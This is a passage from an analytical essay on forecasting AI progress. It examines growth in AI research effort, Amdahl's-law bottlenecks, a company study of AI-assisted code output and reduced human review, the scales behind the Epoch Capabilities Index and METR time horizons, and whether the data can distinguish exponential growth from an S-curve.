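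They conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. This figure compares annual percentage increases, which are 2,400% for AI (25-fold growth) and 4% for humans. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 82, because AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and the number of human researchers doubles every 17.7 years.

A crossing date also requires a starting point. Suppose AI research effort is now a thousandth of the human total. AI's share relative to people then rises by a factor of 25/1.04, or about 24, each year, and the time to catch up is

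t = log(1,000) / log(25/1.04) ≈ 2.2 years

The table starts human effort at 1,000 units. At fivefold growth, the conservative case MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the decade after AI catches up, the answer is 4.4 years.

| Year | Human researchers | AI, 25-fold growth | AI, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,082 | 625 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,125 | 15,625 | 125 |
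| 4 | 1,170 | 390,625 | 625 |
| 5 | 1,217 | 9,765,625 | 3,125 |

If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, the combined effort of people and AI rises by about 6% in the first year and almost tenfold in the third. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little visible change until AI effort approaches the human total, and very fast change after that.

Whether human effort compounds or stands still makes almost no difference here. If the number of researchers didn't grow, AI would catch up about ten days sooner at the faster rate and about six weeks sooner at the slower one. The starting share matters more, since both catch-up times would double if AI effort were a millionth of the human total instead of a thousandth.

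### Are more copies more researchers?

Critics object that compute and efficiency are not units of human labour. The price comparison above uses MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, so it shows how cheaply a company can get a model to reach a given exam score. If a model can't choose a promising research question, 25 copies of it may be no better at choosing one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from parity, when AI collectively contributes as much to research as people do. By then, AI can do almost all of the thinking that research requires, so adding copies of an AI is much like hiring more researchers. They consider it reasonable to assume that research effort rises in line with the number of copies, but acknowledge room for disagreement.

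This is a fair defence of the growth rate after parity, but it does not support the crossing date. The 2.2 years in the example all fall before parity, when the models still lack some of the abilities that research needs. If each copy did a tenth of the work the forecaster assumed, the crossing would come only about nine months later at 25-fold annual growth. But if AI can't do some essential part of the work at all, no number of copies will bring it level with human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, but they base this on AI's gains on benchmarks and longer tasks, not on this calculation.

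Critics also object that the comparison credits AI with better hardware and software but counts people only by number, although people get better computers and programs too. One reply is that a lack of compute may not hold human researchers back much. The critics answer that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to make good use of extra compute, by re-analysing old data and running simulations, and that people could do the same. The asymmetry is real, but correcting it delays the crossing only modestly. Even if better tools raised each researcher's output by 50% every year, the crossing would move from 2.2 years to 2.5 at 25-fold AI growth, and from 4.4 to 5.9 at fivefold growth.

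MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that their conclusion holds even if their growth rate is wrong by a large factor. They write that if AI progress slowed 100-fold, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. If that means growth of 24% a year instead of 2,400%, AI research effort would still grow faster than the human workforce, but starting from a thousandth of the human total, it would take 39 years to catch up. The conclusion that AI effort grows faster than human effort is therefore much more secure than any date for parity.

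### When people remain the bottleneck

AI may greatly outnumber people and still leave them setting the pace, because many jobs include steps that only a person does. Suppose a job takes 40 hours and AI speeds up 80% of it by a factor of 100. Those 32 hours shrink to about 19 minutes, but the other eight hours remain. The whole job now takes 8.3 hours, so it runs only about 4.8 times faster. If p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is the factor by which it does, the general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

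overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 80%, even infinitely fast AI can't make the job more than five times faster. If the AI's speed grows exponentially, starting at twice human speed and doubling every year, output still levels off, with an overall speed-up of 1.7 times in the first year, then 2.5, 3.3, 4.0 and 4.4 in the next four.

Starting several jobs at once doesn't remove the limit. Each job still takes eight hours of a person's time, so someone who works 40 hours a week can finish at most five a week. To finish more, a company must hire more people or hand over more of the remaining steps to AI. If AI took over half of the human share each year, cutting it from 20% to 10% and then 5%, the maximum speed-up would double from 5 to 10 and then 20 times. How long people remain the bottleneck therefore depends mainly on how quickly their share of the work shrinks.

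Research also involves physical experiments, equipment and drug trials, which more thinking can't easily speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these will slow progress, but argue that the slowest field does not hold back all the others, since mathematics can advance while particle physicists wait for a new machine. Their argument applies to fields that advance separately, but not to the steps of a single project. If half of all fields sped up 100-fold and the rest stayed the same, average progress would be about 50 times as fast. But a project that spent half its time on steps that sped up 100-fold would finish only about twice as fast.

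Many of the remaining human steps are decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good decision-making to remain limited by the speed of human brains and by institutional schedules, such as terms of office and the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

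### A company that doubled its output

A software company provides a rare record of what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

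Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the rise, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that the tools raised output 1.46-fold. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used the tools and kept rising as use accumulated.

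The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about 20-fold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

What people achieve with tools can double in little more than a year, far faster than test scores or the number of researchers grow. But one doubling doesn't show that the growth will compound, and He and colleagues say longer records are needed to see whether it levels off. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound on typical gains, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many newer code projects, where the gains were largest.

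Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. This left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Much of the remaining human review became approval without comment. These approvals roughly doubled, while the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

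The flat human line was about right for careful review by people. The company got past the bottleneck by no longer requiring a person to check every change. It is unclear whether this did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals do not capture every defect or show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

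Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests people wrote with AI in a sample of open-source projects received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a much smaller effect across 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI throughout the period, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when weighted by contributor. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both human-written and AI-written code, as would happen if reviewers were spreading about the same amount of attention over more code.

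## Is AI growth exponential, or only on some scales?

AI progress looks steady on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, by about 15 points a year. Progress looks exponential on METR's time horizon, which doubled every few months over the same period.

The two charts can describe the same progress. METR's revised trend for models released since 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days. At 15 points a year, the ECI gains about 5 points in 131 days, so one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 5 ECI points. The table extends both trends from GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes.

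| Days after GPT-5 | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| 131 | 155.4 | 7.1 hours |
| 262 | 160.8 | 14.3 hours |
| 393 | 166.2 | 28.5 hours |

From each row to the next, the ECI column rises by the same amount and the horizon column is multiplied by the same factor. The number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon depends on which METR trend is used. It is under 4 if the horizon doubles every 89 days and about 8 if it doubles every 196 days. Whichever trend is used, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, as ECI does.

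Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. He wrote the forum post as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, and its full title includes the claim that capabilities "have no good y-axis".

The choice of axis does not change the date at which AI is projected to cross a given human line. If that line is an eight-hour task, it lies 1.2 doublings, or about 6 ECI points, above GPT-5, and both trends reach it in about five months. The axis does matter for other claims, such as that progress is speeding up, that one advance was larger than another, or that a new model is ten times better than an old one.

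### What "steady" and "exponential" require

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences also mean equal amounts. A ratio scale adds a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. Claiming that progress is steady requires an interval scale, because steady progress means equal gains in equal times. Exponential progress means growth by equal factors in equal times, so that claim requires a ratio scale.

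Temperature shows how percentage growth depends on where a scale puts its zero. A rise from 10 to 20 to 30 degrees Celsius has equal steps, and so does the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 to 86. But the first step is a 100% increase in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit and 3.5% in kelvins. Only the kelvin percentage is physically meaningful, because only that scale starts at the lowest possible temperature.

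The ECI has no true zero, so a percentage change in its scores doesn't measure how much AI has improved. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. Lewis points out that an earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. A rise from 150 to 165 is an increase of 10%. If Epoch AI had subtracted 140 from every score, the same rise would be from 10 to 25, an increase of 150%.

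Epoch AI agrees that a single ECI value means nothing by itself, but it describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Epoch AI is therefore treating the ECI as an interval scale, and whether that is justified depends on how it builds the index.

### Test scores and chess ratings

A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for correct answers, but not for ability. Someone who gets six maths questions out of ten right has 50% more correct answers than someone who gets four, but isn't necessarily 50% better at maths. A score of zero rarely means a complete lack of ability, and a score of 100% rarely means mastery. Since scores can't pass 100%, a curve that flattens near the top doesn't show that AI has stopped improving.

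Lewis adds that the value of a percentage point depends on the job. An autopilot that gives correct inputs 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, a success rate just above zero could be transformative.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, come closer to a real scale. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

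P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point rating lead gives odds of ten to one, and every further 120 points doubles the odds. A player who gains 120 points a year improves linearly in rating and exponentially in winning odds. The odds have a true zero, because a player of zero strength would lose to everyone. Both descriptions are therefore sound, and they refer to the same games.

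They are sound because being good at chess is close to being likely to win. The link is much weaker elsewhere. If one model beats another on 99.9% of coding problems, its odds are about a thousand to one, but a small advantage that shows up every time would produce the same record. Even in chess, the best programs never lose to people, which would make them infinitely better if odds measured ability. Lewis suggests this is largely because people make clear mistakes and the programs don't. When the programs play each other from the normal starting position, they draw so often that tournament organisers use unbalanced openings to tell them apart.

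### The curve behind the Epoch index

Epoch AI builds its index with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The method lets Epoch AI compare models that took different benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks overlap. Its formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which METR's formula also uses. Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and takes each model's best result across settings. It then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. A model's ECI is its fitted C, converted to the scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

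Suppose α is 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model two units above that difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%, so those two models are three units apart.

The logistic curve σ determines which gains count as equal. On any one benchmark, it treats a rise from 20% to 33% as the same gain as a rise from 80% to 89%, because each doubles the odds of a correct answer. This rule comes from the formula, not the data. Suppose three models released a year apart score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same benchmark. On the logistic curve, the yearly gains are 2.2 and 2.4 units, so progress is nearly steady. On a curve based on the normal distribution, the gains are 1.3 and 1.0 units, so progress is slowing. On the asymmetric Gumbel curve, they are 1.9 and 2.3 units, so progress is speeding up.

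In practice, having many overlapping benchmarks reduces this problem. Lewis expects that a different curve would change the details of the ECI chart but not its broad outline. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The distances matter because benchmarks change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, a small improvement would produce a large jump in score, and the chart of scores could look the same as before. The ECI formula can separate slower progress from narrower benchmarks, but only by relying on the shared curve. Designers also tend to choose benchmarks that distinguish the current models, which Lewis gives as one possible explanation for the apparent acceleration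 in 2024. The data are also sparse. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do. It uses one for simplicity and finds that the results agree with expert assessments. That agreement is a good reason to trust the order of the models and the rough size of the gaps between them, but it is weaker evidence that a 10-point gap means the same at 130 as at 160.

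### What the time horizon adds

Hours have a true zero, so the claim that the time horizon grows exponentially is meaningful. But METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the model's capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. METR's fit therefore also gives an ability that has risen in a roughly straight line, and the growth becomes exponential when METR converts that ability back into hours. Lewis finds that the plain share of METR's tasks that models solve also rises in roughly straight lines, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon.

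The conversion has an empirical basis, because METR timed people on most of the tasks, and human time turned out to be related to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities from their re-analysis without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. This supports METR's chart as a measure of ability on its tasks, if its axis is logarithmic. However, these abilities, like the ECI, depend on a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the relationship between time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

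Lewis proposes that the logarithm fits so well because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to that person's ability. An adult recalls an answer from the times tables much faster than a child can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly. Research on how long people take to answer test questions also suggests this, since ability and difficulty seem to multiply completion times rather than add to them. If this is right, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon, mostly because of how human completion times rise with difficulty.

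His best-known example compares two versions of Claude. He gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one version update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Lewis acknowledges that the example is somewhat unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. At 80% success, the step is only about 40% as large as all the growth before it. Any quantity that more than doubles, such as a bank balance, gains more in that step than in its whole previous history. This seems absurd for AI capability because people don't think most of it was missing three months earlier. On a logarithmic axis, the step is 1.3 doublings, which is large but believable.

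Lewis compares the situation to that of early thermometers but doesn't propose a better axis. Mercury and alcohol gave slightly different scales, and physicists needed a theory of heat to define a degree. Measures of AI differ far more than those scales did, and no such theory exists for them yet.

### Why small gains in reliability lengthen tasks so much

A simple model of long tasks shows how modest improvement on one scale becomes exponential on another. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the length that the model completes half the time:

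n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 69-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.07% |
| 99% | 69 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 93% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.3% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point. The score on a benchmark of 69-step tasks would rise from 50% to 93%, and the length of task a model completes half the time would grow tenfold. When errors are rare, that length is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

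Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% for the length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

Task length grows exponentially only if the error rate falls exponentially, and a forecaster has to justify that separately because the formula doesn't explain why it should. If the error rate started at 1% and fell by a fixed 0.1 percentage points a year, task length would double in five years, reach ten times its starting value in nine and become infinite in ten. If the error rate never fell below 0.1% per step, task length would never exceed 693 steps.

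Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. By turn 15, even the best model in this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, a difference that a one-step test would not have shown.

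In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, this fivefold gap corresponds to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

In the step model, an agent is as likely to fail late in a task as early on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* applies the same assumption to each minute a human would need for the task, so the time horizon acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

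The half-life model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per AI model instead of two. It also explains why doubling times are nearly equal at 50% and 80% success, since halving the failure rate doubles both horizons. It fitted human results less well. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the half-life model implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting their mistakes. AI models have been improving at this too, according to Kwa and colleagues, who read transcripts of failed runs and found later models much better at adapting to errors instead of repeating them.

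In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ stretches or shrinks the time scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls during a task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. If people and AI models had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

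*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this curve can't reveal whether failure becomes less likely within a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have one of ten hours. An agent would succeed at 47% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that would imply 22% success on two-hour tasks. The agent would instead succeed at 44%, because it fails almost all the hard tasks at either length and completes most of the easy ones. Averaging the two groups therefore makes the failure rate appear to fall within a task.

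Repeated runs of the same task offer a way around this. With a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one two-hour run is to succeed. If the start of a task is the riskiest part, the two short runs are less likely to succeed, because the agent has to get through the start twice. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate in any model. The results suggested a rising rate for the five best models in METR's original data, but in the revised data this sign disappeared when he used only tasks that METR had timed people on. Even a clear rise could mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time, rather than that agents get worse as they work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

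Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy at each step of an artificial task and found that it fell as the task went on. When they inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier turns, the model made more mistakes at turn 100, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected. So the failure rate does rise in some models on this task, but developers can remove at least one of its causes.

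The dispute matters most for high reliability. The ten-minute 99% horizon given earlier, for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assumes a constant failure rate. On a Weibull curve with k at 0.6, it shrinks to about 37 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Doubling times are much less uncertain because k, as Hamilton found, hardly changed as models improved. Progress came from changes in λ, which lengthen the horizon by the same factor at every success rate.

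### "5,000 times more capable"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI in 2030 could be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. It extends METR's trend for 80% horizons, using a doubling time of seven months. A 5,000-fold increase takes 12.3 doublings, or a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in 2023.

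The data support a claim about task length. GPT-4's 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, or 42 seconds, a 5,000-fold increase would bring it to 58 hours. The forecast is then that by 2030 AI will have an 80% chance of completing a software task that takes a person about a week and a half of work. This is a striking prediction, but it doesn't measure how many times more capable the AI would be.

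Other scales give very different figures for the same progress. The time horizon would take about four and a half years to grow 200-fold from GPT-5's level. If the ECI kept rising by 15 points a year, it would go from 150 to about 217 in that time, an increase of 45%. In the step model, a 200-fold gain in length could come from raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.995%, or about one percentage point. All three figures describe the same extrapolation, and nothing in the data makes "200 times" a better summary of capability than "45%" or "one percentage point".

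O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. That is a separate problem, because even if the trend held for every kind of work, the multiple would still describe task length. Their broader warning, that society may underestimate how fast AI is changing, doesn't depend on the multiple. Software that could reliably do a week and a half of skilled work would affect employers and workers whatever its capability was on a more accurate scale.

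### Work is paid by the hour

This points to the best reply to Lewis. Employers pay for labour by the hour, as Sinha and colleagues note, so the length of the tasks a model can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions. On this view, hours of work matter in themselves, even if the time horizon doesn't measure some deeper capability. Hours also form a ratio scale, and the horizon measured in them has grown exponentially. Lewis grants that "twice as long" is a reasonable candidate for "twice as productive".

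The time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, not how much work it can do. For example, a firm's tasks might range from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes, with a tenth of its paid hours in each doubling of length. Ignoring tasks that fail, each doubling of the horizon would let AI do another tenth of those hours. The horizon would grow exponentially, while the share of work that AI can do would grow linearly until it reached 100%. A firm with most of its hours in very long tasks would see little change at first and much more later. The value of a longer horizon therefore depends on how a firm's hours are spread across tasks of different lengths, which METR's chart doesn't show.

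The evidence so far suggests that time horizons are loosely connected to AI's effect on software development. As horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of how AI affects software developers' speed went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, though the later estimate comes with many caveats. Lewis also sees a mismatch in the other direction. He thinks coding agents have already transformed software engineering, yet the time horizon stayed on its existing trend.

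For these reasons he considers economic measures the least bad option. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a companion post, likewise recommends data on usage, economic impact and willingness to pay, and suggests showing sample outputs from old and new models side by side. It acknowledges that such data arrive later and are harder to collect than benchmark scores. Money does have a true zero, so spending on AI can grow exponentially without dispute over the scale, but spending also reflects prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt the technology.

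## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

An exponential eventually exceeds any fixed level of human capacity, but an S-curve may flatten out below it. The two are nearly identical at first, so telling which one AI is following means detecting a small gap. The percentage by which a logistic S-curve falls below the exponential it started on equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 20% of its ceiling, the curve is 20% below the exponential, and its growth rate is 20% lower than at the start.

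The table gives the time before the inflection point in doublings of the original exponential. The last column assumes the doubling time started at 131 days, METR's figure for models released since 2023.

| Doublings before the inflection point | Gap below the original exponential | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 135 days |
| 3 | 11% | 147 days |
| 2 | 20% | 164 days |
| 1 | 33% | 197 days |
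| 0 | 50% | 262 days |

Three doublings before the inflection point, or about thirteen months at this rate, the horizon would be only 11% lower than if growth had no limit.

METR's measurements are too coarse to show a gap of that size. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) puts its error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. A logistic curve doesn't fall that far below the original exponential until its inflection point, where it is half as high. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because their results tend to rise and fall together, and a trend through many models is more precise still. But two doublings before the inflection point, the doubling time would have lengthened by 33 days, which is less than the 42-day difference between METR's doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024.

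The choice of analysis matters as much. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is as large as the gap between an exponential and an S-curve two doublings before the inflection point. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that fitting other reasonable curves to success against task length lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Excluding public tasks reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the alternatives lower the newest models' horizons and have less effect on older ones, a pattern that would look much like the start of a plateau.

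### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

Suppose a model's horizon is 10 minutes in the first year, 20 in the second and about 40 in the third. The ceiling of the logistic curve through these points depends heavily on the third measurement.

| Third measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 38 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 39 minutes | 400 minutes |
| 40 minutes | none (exponential) |

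Raising the last measurement by 8%, from 36 to 39 minutes, quadruples the ceiling. If the last measurement is 41 minutes, the same formula gives a curve that reaches infinity within six years. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to its series because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" and because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down.

The problem also arises outside AI. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) examines what measurements from different stages of logistic growth can reveal about it. With data from only the early and middle stages, the range of plausible ceilings is extremely wide.

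More data of the same kind may not help either. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If enthusiasts behave differently from everyone else, their purchases can't be used to predict how many other people will eventually buy it. A logistic curve fitted to the early sales will still give an estimate of the ceiling, but with "spurious certainty".

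A logistic curve also has a built-in advantage over an exponential when researchers compare fits. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) explains that the exponential is the special case of the logistic formula in which the ceiling is arbitrarily high. A logistic curve can therefore always fit the data at least as well, and random error usually lets it fit slightly better, so a closer fit to past data is weak evidence of a ceiling.

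### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, make the best-known case for an S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. They say METR had set the S-curve aside because its own fit put the inflection point far in the future.

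Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone can't rule out either shape, so they also propose a reason for growth to slow. They divide a model's capability into two parts. Base capability comes mainly from larger models and more data. Reasoning capability comes from training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

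horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base and reasoning capability each follow a separate curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both curves are S-curves, base capability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, the gains from scale were shrinking just as reasoning began to add new ones, so the combination looked like a single exponential.

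The researchers also tried the two-part model with exponentials and with splines, flexible curves made of joined pieces. The table shows how far each version was from METR's estimates. The last column is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
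| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because the models were fitted in different ways. They fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Only the simple S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in the table, and its error is by far the smallest. The last row shows the effect of these differences. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials becomes a single exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly, but its error is more than eight times as large.

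### What stacked S-curves can and cannot explain

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about capability that is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. If three technologies each start out doubling every year, their product at first grows eightfold a year. The product then grows fourfold a year after the first technology levels off, twofold after the second, and not at all after the third. They prove that this pattern holds to within constant factors.

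It shows how a product of S-curves can rise for a long time and then flatten. But in this example the product's doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 6 and then 12, while METR's doubling time has shortened. The theorem assumes that every technology is improving from the start. Reasoning training came later, and the fitted model lets it add growth when it arrives. The theorem therefore explains how growth might end better than it explains why growth sped up.

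Kurzweil used the same picture of successive S-curves to argue that growth would continue. Ge and colleagues differ from him mainly over whether the next technology will arrive on time. They interpret METR's forecast as assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely that is.

Stacks of S-curves sometimes end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

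### How the simple S-curve fared

Measuring errors in minutes makes the early models almost irrelevant to the fit. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137 on METR's original tasks. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of zero is wrong by 4 minutes, which counts no more than a 3% error on GPT-5. On METR's logarithmic scale, putting GPT-4 at 1 minute instead of 4 counts as much as putting GPT-5 at 34 minutes instead of 137.

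Giving old models little weight can be justified, since GPT-2's results may be irrelevant to a forecast for 2027. But the simple S-curve, which has three adjustable parameters, then depends mostly on the eight models from o1-preview onwards, and only three of those came out after the supposed inflection point.

The ceiling provides a stricter test, because it is twice the curve's height at its inflection point in June 2025. Two models released on either side of that date give a rough estimate of the height. o3, released in April, had a horizon of about 90 minutes according to a forum post by tdko, and 110 minutes according to Kwa and colleagues. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 137 minutes. Doubling the lowest and highest of these figures puts the ceiling between 3 hours and about 4 hours 35 minutes.

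On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its series with a higher horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 15 models don't include Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate alone would not have settled much, because its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR measured the next two models on its revised tasks, which also gave higher values for o3 and GPT-5. With those values, the simple S-curve's ceiling is between about 4 and 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, is above that range, but some doubt remains because its interval starts at 5.3 hours and its horizon without the public tasks is barely over 7. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is more than twice the top of the range. Measurements that long are unreliable, but only a very large error could make this one consistent with the simple S-curve, so a plateau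 at 4 to 7 hours is no longer plausible.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts Ge and colleagues' paper at the top of a list of S-curves that forecasters announced too early. The list also includes United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off, and a long series of forecasts that solar power growth was about to stall. These examples illustrate how tempting the mistake is, but we can't tell from them how often it happens, because the list contains only failures.

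### What later data can decide

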